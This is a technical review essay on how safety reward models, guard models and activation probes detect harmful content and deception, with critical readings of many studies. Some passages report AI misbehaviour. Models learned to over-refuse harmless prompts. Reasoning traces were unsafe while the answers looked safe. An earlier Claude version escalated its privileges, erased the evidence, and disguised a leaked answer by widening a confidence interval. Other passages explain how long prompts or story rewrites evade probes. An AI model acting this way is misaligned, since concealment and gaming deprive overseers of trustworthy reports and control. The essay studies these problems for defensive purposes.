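A model trained with a safety reward can pick up shortcuts of its own. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed reasoning models through reinforcement learning and found that the reward came close to its maximum within about 40 steps. Refusals of harmless prompts kept rising between steps 40 and 100, which the reward curve did not show. The models had apparently learned to refuse prompts containing words such as "exploit", whatever the user wanted.

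### What benchmarks show

Reward models look strong on safety in standard tests. In RewardBench 2, a model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, all from mid-2025 or earlier, score between 88% and 97% on its 450 safety prompts. The overall leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on following precise instructions.

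The safety score partly depends on how Malik and colleagues built that part of the test. Each item has one answer that doesn't comply and three that do, and the non-compliant answer is always correct. A scorer that simply favoured refusals would therefore do well, because complying is never the right choice in these items.

Safety scorers do worse under harder conditions. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered inputs in ways that might occur in real use and found that nearly all the reward models it tested became unreliable on safety items. In *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), which covers tasks where a model takes several actions in a row, GPT-4o judged safety correctly in 39.2% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 22.4%. Both are 2024 models, so these figures are better evidence of how much harder agent tasks are than of how well current judges perform.

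Text scorers tend to miss the same harmful answers, which limits the benefit of adding a second one. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm. Of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, Jev passed 30 as safe with at least 93% confidence. It never flagged a harmless answer with that much confidence. Two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, confidently missed 10.9% and 12.4% of the harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of Jev's 30, compared with about three if their errors had been independent. Lee and colleagues then gave stronger judges, including frontier models, ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed late in a training run, and no judge caught more than one.

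### Wrong answers that win

Reward models can also score a convincing error above a correct answer. For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues instructed models to write answers with subtle factual mistakes and mixed these with ordinary answers. Skywork's reward model ranked the accurate answer first in 84.6% of cases, and the weakest of the 21 listed models did so in 67.4%. In the remaining cases, training on the score would have rewarded a false statement. Some of those failures may be labeling errors, since two language models decided which answers were accurate.

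Explicit attempts at persuasion have had less effect on judges. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added a fake authoritative source to answers, about half the judges rated those answers as *less* safe, and none clearly favoured them. Lee and colleagues added opinions, appeals to authority and claims of safety to the end of harmful answers, but these rarely changed Jev's verdict. Judges thus seem more easily misled by a plausible mistake than by an assurance that the answer has no mistakes. Human raters face the same difficulty when they can't check an answer. In the installation example from Lang and colleagues, raters preferred a clean log to one that showed the error.

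### A reward model that takes a written policy

Ordinary reward models and many guard models learn one standard of safety during training. If the standard changes, developers have to collect new labels and retrain the model. Jiang and colleagues instead put the safety policy into the model's input, so the same answer can get different scores under different policies.

Jiang and colleagues needed training examples in which the verdict depends on the policy. For each category of harm, a language model wrote guidelines of varying strictness, such as one that forbids all violent content and one that permits milder kinds. Language models don't always follow instructions, so the researchers tested each pair of guidelines on real conversations. They kept a pair only if they could be confident that the stricter guideline flagged more than 95% of what the looser one did. A preference loss like the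 one above then trains the scorer to order the two guidelines by strictness, while a second loss trains it to output "safe" or "unsafe". In a manual check of 100 pairs, 85% had the intended order.

On CoSApien, which tests policies the model had not seen, it reached an F1 of 0.946, compared with 0.840 for Llama Guard 3. (F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) On DynaBench, which has longer custom policies, it scored 0.758 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.131. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general model that Jiang and colleagues started from, already scored 0.734 on DynaBench with the policy in its prompt. Most of the advantage over Llama Guard on DynaBench therefore comes from using a model that can follow written instructions.

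The model still applies some of the standards from its training when the policy omits them, so a developer who wants to permit something has to allow it explicitly. Under a strict policy, the model flagged 84.3% of the answers that violated a given category. Deleting the category from the policy lowered that rate by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with a rule that expressly allowed the content lowered it by 70.8 points.

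Jiang and colleagues also used the model as a reward for training Mistral-7B with reinforcement learning under five policies. In all five, the resulting answers were safer and more helpful than with Llama Guard 3 as the scorer. They were more helpful but less safe than with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the scorer. For an Arab publisher's policy, for instance, safety was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and helpfulness was 4.75, compared with 3.80.

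A written policy addresses labels that are outdated or too coarse about severity. It doesn't stop the scorer from learning style cues, and it can't supply facts that the scorer lacks. Jiang and colleagues did not study whether a model trained on the reward could learn to exploit it.

### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often base the safety reward on the answer alone. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the reasoning and the answer differ in safety. It counts reasoning as safe if at least one sentence recognises the harm and acts on that recognition, or if a guard model classifies the whole trace as harmless. A response is a mismatch if only its reasoning or only its answer is safe.

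On the StrongREJECT set of harmful requests, the mismatch rate ranged from 0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 26.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Zhou and colleagues call this "deceptive safety alignment", but the rate counts both harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer and safe reasoning followed by a harmful answer. An ordinary answer scorer could catch the second kind, which must make up more than half of the 14-billion-parameter model's mismatches, because at least 65.8% of its reasoning traces were safe but only 61.0% of its answers were.

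A scorer that receives only the answer misses unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer, and this shows most clearly under attack. When an attacker supplied the first words of the reasoning, Gemma4-8B still gave safe answers to 97.4% of the requests, but in 37.4% of its responses the reasoning and the answer did not match in safety. Unsafe answers can account for at most 2.6 percentage points of these mismatches, so at least 34.8% of all responses had unsafe reasoning and a safe answer. An answer-only scorer would have given those responses full marks.

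Zhou and colleagues' remedy, SARA, scores the two parts separately. For a harmful prompt the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{cot}\,R_{SA} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{ans}, \qquad R_{SA} = 1 - \frac{k}{N}$$

where $R_{cot}$ and $R_{ans}$ are a guard model's safety scores for the reasoning and the answer, $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the number of sentences before the first one that recognises the harm and acts on it. If that happens in the third of ten sentences, $R_{SA}$ is 0.8. With a reasoning score of 0.9 and a perfect answer, the reward is 0.36 + 0.5 = 0.86. If it never happens, $R_{SA}$ is zero and the same answer earns 0.5. An answer-only reward would be 1 both times.

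With the same prompts and an 8-billion-parameter model, SARA produced fewer mismatches under attack than a method that rewards only the answer (14.7% versus 29.1%), but also slightly fewer safe answers (97.4% versus 99.4%). Without an attack, the mismatch rates were nearly the same (3.6% versus 3.7%), and SARA again gave fewer safe answers (95.4% versus 98.8%). So SARA mainly helps when somebody tampers with the reasoning, and it makes answers somewhat less safe.

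The judge that looks for safety-aware sentences supplies part of the training reward and then helps grade the result. Its verdicts agreed with people's in 95% of cases, but part of the improvement may also come from the model learning to write sentences that satisfy this particular judge.

A text scorer that also scores the reasoning catches harmful plans that a model writes down but leaves out of its answer. The reasoning is still text, so two models that write the same words get the same reward.

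## How are detectors built from internal features, and do they find harmful content better?

A guard model reduces a conversation to one word, and a standard reward model reduces it to one number computed from the last layer. Jiao and colleagues argue that this neglects fine-grained features of harm that the network has already computed in its middle layers, and that a detector that reads those features should outperform one that reads only the final output. Their detector, SIREN, reads every layer.

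### Why the middle layers might show more

The argument rests on what the different layers of a language model do. Early layers mostly represent words and grammar. Middle layers represent meaning, including concepts such as harmfulness and malicious intent, and the last layers use this to predict the next token. Suppose an answer about a toxic chemical ends with "then leave it to cool". The last layer can predict the next word, perhaps "overnight", without keeping the toxicity in an easily readable form, but a middle layer may still have it.

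Jiao and colleagues tested this by training a linear probe on each layer of Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, and averaging each probe's F1 score over seven safety benchmarks. Probes on the middle layers scored highest, peaking at about 79, and the probe on the last layer scored lower.

The peak in the middle layers shows where a linear probe can most easily pick out harm, not where the model holds the most information. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so the middle layers can't contain information about the text that was missing from the bottom layer. The peak also comes from a model that nobody had trained to judge safety. Fine-tuning a guard model teaches its last layer to keep the information needed for the verdict. Qwen3Guard-4B, a guard model built on the same network, scores 83.4, about four points above the best single-layer probe, even though the probe had training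 examples from the same benchmarks.

### One classifier per layer

A detector can combine several layers if one isn't enough. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that does this in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*. It runs the prompt and a candidate answer through the language model and takes the last token's activation at every layer. Each layer has its own linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with as wide a gap as possible. A softmax gate, a set of positive weights that add up to 1, combines the layers' scores into one reward. If three layers score an answer 0.2, 2.0 and 0.5 and their weights are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the reward is 0.02 + 1.40 + 0.10 = 1.52.

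Training uses pairs of better and worse answers, as with an ordinary reward model, but the loss includes a margin $\mu$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(h_c) - R(h_r) - \mu\big)$$

Here $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the activations for the chosen and the rejected answer. If the chosen answer scores 1.5 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.20 without a margin and 0.47 with a margin of 1, so training with the margin keeps widening the gap between answers that the model already orders correctly.

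Deng and colleagues used the reward to pick the best of several answers from models without safety training. Two guard models then judged the chosen answers on three sets of harmful prompts. The average share of unsafe answers fell from 41.1% to 25.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 26.1% to 14.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. It fell only slightly for the larger Llama-2-13B, from 38.4% to 36.3%.

They also used the reward to reorder preference pairs during fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Llama-2-7B then gave unsafe answers 21.4% of the time, compared with 25.7% after ordinary DPO. Another method reached 17.1% by sampling new answers in every epoch and scoring them with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. It took 688 times as much computation as basic supervised fine-tuning, whereas the internal reward took 2.1 times as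 much. The method with the separate reward model also used new answers, so its four-point advantage can't be attributed to the scorer alone.

### How SIREN selects its features

SIREN selects individual entries of the activations, which Jiao and colleagues call safety neurons. It first averages each layer's activations over all tokens and trains a linear probe on the result. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them towards zero. SIREN then ranks the entries by weight and keeps the smallest set whose combined share of the total weight passes a threshold. If four entries hold 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% and the threshold is 60%, it keeps the first two.

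Next, each layer gets a weight that depends on $f_l$, the F1 score of its probe on held-out data:

$$\alpha_l = \frac{f_l - f_{min}}{f_{max} - f_{min}}$$

If the layers' scores range from 69 to 79, a layer that scores 77 gets a weight of 0.8, and the worst layer gets a weight of zero, which drops it. A small neural network with two or three hidden layers then classifies the text using the weighted entries from all layers together.

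SIREN needs few entries to score well. On Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 84.0 with 571 of 32,706 entries and 85.8 with 4,214. Weighting the layers by their scores instead of equally added about 1.3 points.

With Qwen3-4B, the complete detector averages 86.7, about eight points more than the best single-layer probe. Jiao and colleagues credit the combination of layers, but SIREN also replaces a linear classifier with a nonlinear one, which could also explain the gain. Two other results support their reading. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained linear and nonlinear probes on single layers of four models to recognise harmful prompts. Their polynomial probe starts from a linear score and adds terms for products of two to five activation entries. These terms raised F1 on the test set by only 0.04 to 1.35 points, so nonlinearity alone helped little. Cunningham and colleagues,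 who built the filter for Anthropic, kept their probe linear and varied the number of layers. It missed the fewest attacks, about 1.4%, when it used all the layers.

### SIREN against guard models

Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models built from the same general-purpose networks. The scores are F1, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes and then over the seven benchmarks.

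| Starting network | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 (Llama Guard 3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 (Llama Guard 3) |

SIREN has the higher average in every comparison, but Qwen3Guard scores higher on two benchmarks. On WildGuard, which contributes more training examples than any other benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 90.6 and SIREN 88.3. On ToxicChat the scores are 84.9 and 83.5. More than half of SIREN's overall lead over Qwen3Guard comes from OpenAI Moderation, where SIREN scores 91.2 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard 78.3. Without that benchmark, SIREN's average lead over the 4-billion-parameter version falls from 3.3 points to 1.7.

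The bigger problem is the difference in training data. SIREN learned from about 237,000 examples in the training splits of these same seven benchmarks, while the guard models ran as released. Benchmarks disagree about where harm begins, and a detector trained on each one can learn its conventions. The table therefore mixes the effect of reading internal features with the effect of training on data from the same benchmarks.

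SIREN's precision and recall stay close together on every benchmark, whereas Qwen3Guard-0.6B catches 95% of the harmful examples in SafeRLHF but only 63% in Aegis. Jiao and colleagues take this as a sign that general-purpose models already represent harm consistently, but training on every benchmark's labels would produce the same pattern.

Fitting SIREN to the guard models' activations also raised scores, from 83.4 to 87.6 for Qwen3Guard-4B and from 77.0 to 87.1 for Llama Guard 3 8B. A guard model's activations evidently allow more accurate verdicts than its written output, at least for someone who has the benchmark's labels. SIREN scores within a point of these figures on the untuned networks, so the guards' safety training seems to have added little useful information to their activations. To separate the effect of using activations from that of training on the labeled data, one would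 have to fine-tune an ordinary guard model on the same 237,000 examples and compare it with SIREN.

The fairest evidence comes from Think, a benchmark that SIREN had not trained on. The developers of Qwen3Guard built it from the reasoning traces of three models given harmful prompts, and people marked the unsafe parts. SIREN beat the guard models on all three models' traces, by an average of 11.2 F1 points in the 8-billion-parameter comparison with Llama Guard 3. Familiarity with the benchmarks therefore doesn't fully explain SIREN's advantage, though a broader or better-matched collection of training examples may contribute to it.

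SIREN also caught more of the unsafe traces than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a version of the guard built to check text token by token. The comparison used a fixed cutoff of 0.5 and only traces with unsafe content, so it doesn't measure how often either detector would interrupt a harmless trace.

### How averaging hides a short harmful passage

An internal detector reads thousands of numbers per token, but it usually has to reduce them to one score for the whole text, and local cues can disappear at that step. Take a text of 200 tokens in which 10 tokens in a row score 0.95 for harm and the other 190 score 0.05. The mean is

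$$\frac{10 \times 0.95 + 190 \times 0.05}{200} = 0.095$$

With a cutoff of 0.5, the text passes as harmless. If the detector instead averages over each window of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result, it gets 0.95 from the same activations. SIREN also averages over tokens, so a long harmless passage can dilute a short harmful one.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but the test also included very long ones, in which a request appeared before, after or between large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

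| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention over all tokens | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest single token, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The mean-pooled linear probe could recognise harmful requests, missing only 13.69% of short attacks, but it failed when prompts were long. An *attention probe* is meant to avoid dilution by learning a relevance weight for each token as well as a score, then taking the weighted average of the scores. But the small weights of ordinary tokens add up over a long prompt. If each of 10 harmful tokens gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, they still make up less than 0.2% of the total weight among 900,000 tokens.

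Taking the highest token causes the opposite error. Suppose each token has a one-in-a-million chance of a spurious high score. Over 900,000 tokens, and assuming that these accidents are independent, at least one occurs about 59% of the time. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines the two ideas. It computes a weighted average within each 10-token window and keeps the highest:

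$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the token's score and $a_j$ its relevance weight. A single odd token can no longer easily set off the alarm, and a distant stretch of code can't dilute a harmful sentence.

Training on long prompts also fixed the problem. An attention probe over all tokens then missed 1.34% of the long attacks and flagged 1.17% of the harmless prompts. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for such long texts don't fit into the processors' memory.

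Windows aren't always the better choice. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. Probes that used every token did best, and those that used only the highest-scoring token or window did worse on most of the datasets. The stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, whereas a request for a cyberattack can fit into one sentence.

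### Training a probe to watch an answer as it appears

A production filter has to classify text while the model is still writing it, but its training labels usually cover whole exchanges. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training on their labels teaches a probe to give that opening a 50% probability of harm.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. During training, their probe averages its scores over the last 16 tokens, so one stray token has little effect. The loss then gives each position a weight that grows exponentially with its averaged score $\bar z_t$:

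$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\bar z_k)}$$

If three positions score −3, −2 and 2, their weights are 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%. In a harmful answer, nearly all of the training signal goes to the passage that already looks harmful, so the probe is barely penalised for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless answer, the same rule heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which suits a filter that ends the answer after one alarm. Each of the two changes lowered the share of successful attacks, and combining them lowered it most.

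The probe reads Claude's activations as the model writes, but a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the probe's training examples. The probe therefore learns, in part, to reproduce the text classifier's labels using much less compute.

### Comparisons on matched training data

Two studies trained the internal detector and the text scorer on the same kind of examples, which makes their results much less ambiguous than SIREN's. Neither found the internal detector clearly more accurate.

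McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write a set of high-stakes and low-stakes requests, then trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They used the same set to fine-tune smaller language models with a linear head on the last layer, the standard design for a reward model. They tested on six datasets from other sources, using GPT-4o to label the examples and removing ambiguous cases.

The best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91. They beat the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models and Gemma-3-12B, but did worse than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and two larger models that were prompted but not fine-tuned, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%.

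The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it read a 70-billion-parameter network, while the fine-tuned models were much smaller. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the Gemma-3-12B result may reflect poor tuning, so the probe's win over that model is weaker evidence than its loss to the smaller Llama. The probe also sometimes relied on surface cues. It rated a harmless question about leaving through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not without the word "emergency".

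Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two text classifiers trained on the same kind of exchanges, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model about a third of its size. The test set contained about 7,000 attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, made by people whose attempts were not in the training data. Each detector's cutoff was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

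The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the Haiku classifier. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Detectors with equal refusal rates on ordinary chat can therefore differ in how often they flag a chemist's legitimate questions, which resemble harmful ones.

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with Gemini models that were given a written instruction but not trained on the examples, so the probes had the advantage of training data. Their error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. On that measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%, the selected probe 2.64%, the smaller Flash Lite 3.71% and the mean-pooled linear probe 6.18%. Kramár and colleagues write that one probe outperforms all the language models, but in their results Flash and Pro have lower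 error than every probe. The gap between the selected probe and Flash was largest for attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, where the probe missed 42.46% and Flash missed 20.65%.

### Harm without alarming words

Internal features might have more to offer where harmful text doesn't look harmful, such as a friendly reply that encourages someone to skip treatment. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for such cases, with three small linear probes on one layer of Qwen3-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. One probe estimates whether harmful content is about to begin. Another looks for signs of safe support, which count against an alarm, and a third measures whether the answer is drifting in an unsafe direction for its prompt. The monitor combines them as

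$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$$

where $f_t$, $c_t$ and $r_t$ are the three scores and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their influence. With scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.5 and both settings at 1, the result is 1.3. To smooth the signal, the monitor adds 30% of this value to 70% of the previous running score.

The three probes have 387 trained parameters in total. They were trained on other datasets, mostly of explicit harm, so they had to transfer to subtler cases. With Qwen3-8B, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.714 on DiaSafety, a set of conversational replies, compared with 0.683 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B. On a set of harmful advice, the monitor scored 0.858 and the guard 0.822. The 95% intervals overlap on both sets, and the guard had a slightly higher area under the precision–recall curve on DiaSafety. An AUROC of 0.714 is also low for a monitor that would interrupt users.

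These two tests can't establish *AERIC*'s suggestion that hidden states hold information about what comes next that the text does not fully reveal, because they use ready-made replies that Qwen3-8B reads but did not write. In another test, the model wrote its own answers to harmful requests, and the monitor raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64% of the prompts from HarmBench. The test counted alarms without checking whether each stopped answer would have become harmful. The cutoff also allowed alarms on up to 10% of the safe examples used for calibration, a hundred times the refusal rate that Anthropic's researchers set for their comparison.

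### A probe first, then a text classifier

The case for internal detectors is much stronger on computation, because a probe can reuse the generating model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. In *AERIC*'s tests, the monitor increased response time by 2.3%, while Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B increased it by 79.4%.

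This makes a probe well suited to the first stage of a two-stage filter. In the production system at Anthropic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to a text classifier. For those exchanges the system combines both scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{probe} + 0.45\,z_{classifier}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −1, the result is 0.65, so a confident probe can outvote a mildly reassuring classifier.

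An earlier version of the system used a small text classifier as the first stage, which ran on all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the total cost. Replacing the classifier with a probe cut the total cost to about an eighth of what it had been.

It is less clear whether the new system is also harder to defeat. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier version. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, and would produce one or none about half the time by chance. The new system refused a slightly higher share of production traffic, 0.050% compared with 0.036%.

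Kramár and colleagues apply two cutoffs to their probe's score. Prompts below the lower cutoff pass, prompts above the upper one trigger an alarm, and only those in between go to a language model. Combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probe had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap widely.

McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases closest to the middle of the probe's ranking to a language model and averaged its scores with the probe's. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, checking 40% of cases was as accurate as checking all of them. The same arrangement did not beat their strongest model, an instructed Llama-3.3-70B, but it came close with much less computation.

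Oldfield and colleagues apply the idea within a single probe. They argue that even the minimum compute a language-model monitor needs is too much when most requests are harmless, while a linear probe can't use more compute on hard cases. Their polynomial probe computes its linear part first and adds the higher-order terms only if the result is uncertain. It was often as accurate as the full polynomial and used only slightly more compute on average than the linear probe. They present it as a complement to language-model monitors, which could still handle the hardest cases as a last stage.

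### Information, training data or cost

The best-supported advantage of detectors built from internal features is that they need less computation, but most of that saving depends on reading the generating model's own activations. A detector on a separate network has to run that network over the text first. Jiao and colleagues estimate that SIREN then needs about a quarter of a guard model's computation, because it makes one pass while the guard model has to generate its verdict. This saving is useful but far smaller than a factor of 20,000.

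Differences in training data can affect scores as much as the choice between the two kinds of scorer. Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe on Gemma-3-27B scored 97.8 on held-out examples from its training collection but 88.0 on the official test set, a drop of nearly ten points. Their most elaborate probe improved the score by less than one point. When McKenzie and colleagues added as few as 32 labelled examples from the datasets they were testing on, their probe improved markedly, and with more examples it outperformed the instructed Llama-3.3-70B. They did not give the competing language models the same extra examples. Training data probably explains much of SIREN's lead over the guard models, although the result on Think suggests that something else contributes.

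It is harder to show that internal features supply information the text lacks. The most suggestive evidence is that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, the two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with the Haiku classifier's. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the best weighting on the test set, which inflates the result a little, but equal weights did almost as well.

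However, detectors can make different mistakes even when they have the same information. Jiao and colleagues combined SIREN detectors from several networks that had all processed the same text, and the best combination scored 87.7, a point above the best single detector. None of those networks had written the text, so the improvement came from combining networks that process it differently. The probe at Anthropic may help for the same reason. Training a probe on an equally large outside network, run over the same exchanges, would show how much of the benefit depends on Claude's own state.

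McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some safety-critical states can be detected only from activations. Harmful content is unlikely to be an example, because it is a property of the text. Whether a model believes what it wrote is a more likely one.

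## Do internal features reveal deception that the text does not show?

The same false statement can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. Developers have looked for this difference inside the models they release, where nobody knows for certain what the model believed. Researchers have also looked inside models they trained to keep a secret, so they know what the model is hiding.

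### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a large search of the model's activations. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network and listed concepts to look for, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the reward to earn a high one). An automated pipeline built contrasting examples for each concept, and the researchers used these to identify matching features.

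They then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's highest value fell in the top 1% for a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers dropped groups in which a feature was active for an ordinary reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction about a liar, and read the most worrying of the rest. They sometimes fixed training problems they found this way, but never used the features directly as a reward. Because the method selects unusual cases, its examples show what can happen but not how often it does.

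Two episodes from internal use of earlier versions involved a cover-up. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have. It wrote the code to erase itself afterwards and explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation were active as it ran the cleanup, which suggested a less innocent reason than the one in the comment. But the text also contained some evidence for a suspicious reader, because the model had called its plan "sneaky" and the self-erasing code was visible.

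In the other episode, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked number and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion, writing in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". A text scorer that read this reasoning could have caught the cover-up. The activations were mainly useful for judging the search, because its wording didn't show whether the model had broken the rule on purpose.

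Clear cover-ups turned up in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and Anthropic found none from the final version.

### How often the model recognised a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic measured such recognition in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, after removing those that mentioned testing or monitoring. A tool called an activation verbaliser produced a short description of the model's activation just before each of its turns, and a grader checked the descriptions for signs that the model took the situation for a test.

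Two figures from this work are cited, 7.6% and 29%. The model showed awareness of a test in 7.6% of its turns, usually without writing so. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no sign of awareness. The 29% figure appears in the summary of findings as a share of "transcripts". It matches a count of conversations, of which 71.3% showed no unwritten awareness at any turn, leaving 28.7%.

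The figures are compatible because a conversation counts as showing awareness if even one of its many turns does. If each turn independently had a 7.6% chance of showing awareness, about 27% of four-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn. Some investigations ran several conversations with the model, and most of these investigations contained some unwritten awareness.

As a control, the researchers applied the verbaliser to about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions and found awareness of being tested in seven, or 0.3%. The verbaliser therefore doesn't flag such awareness indiscriminately, although false alarms may be more common in high-stakes conversations than in routine coding. A difference-of-means probe for the same concept was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so the percentages depend considerably on the tool.

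### Turning an activation into a description

The verbaliser is half of a *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe in detail. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation into a paragraph of English. One copy of the model under study, the verbaliser, takes in an activation $h$ where it would normally take in a token and writes a description $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and tries to rebuild $h$. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}(z)$:

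$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when its description lets the reconstructor reproduce the activation more accurately. The fraction of variance explained measures progress by comparing the reconstructor's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average guess has an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor an error of 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

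This objective does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Both copies therefore first learn from ordinary summaries of text, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far. Without that initial training, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method helped explain why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before any plausible cue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They found such examples in the data. This is good evidence for the method because people could check the resulting claim without using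 the method.

In another case that looked like deception but probably wasn't, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported answer, not before it. A separate method, which traces which features influence an output, showed the model had computed 491 in advance and relied more on that value than on the calculator's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

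They also checked the measurement of test awareness. Since nobody can observe what a model believes, they changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the measurement changed as expected. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and fell when they weakened it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise.

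In ten of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, the method found awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. A transcript counted if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed awareness, so the percentages depend on how many tokens are sampled. They are better for comparing evaluations than for estimating the probability that the model believed it was being tested. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model's text expressed, apparently because the sampled tokens missed the relevant passage.

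### When a fluent description is wrong

The descriptions often contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the input, not claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones that matter for deception.

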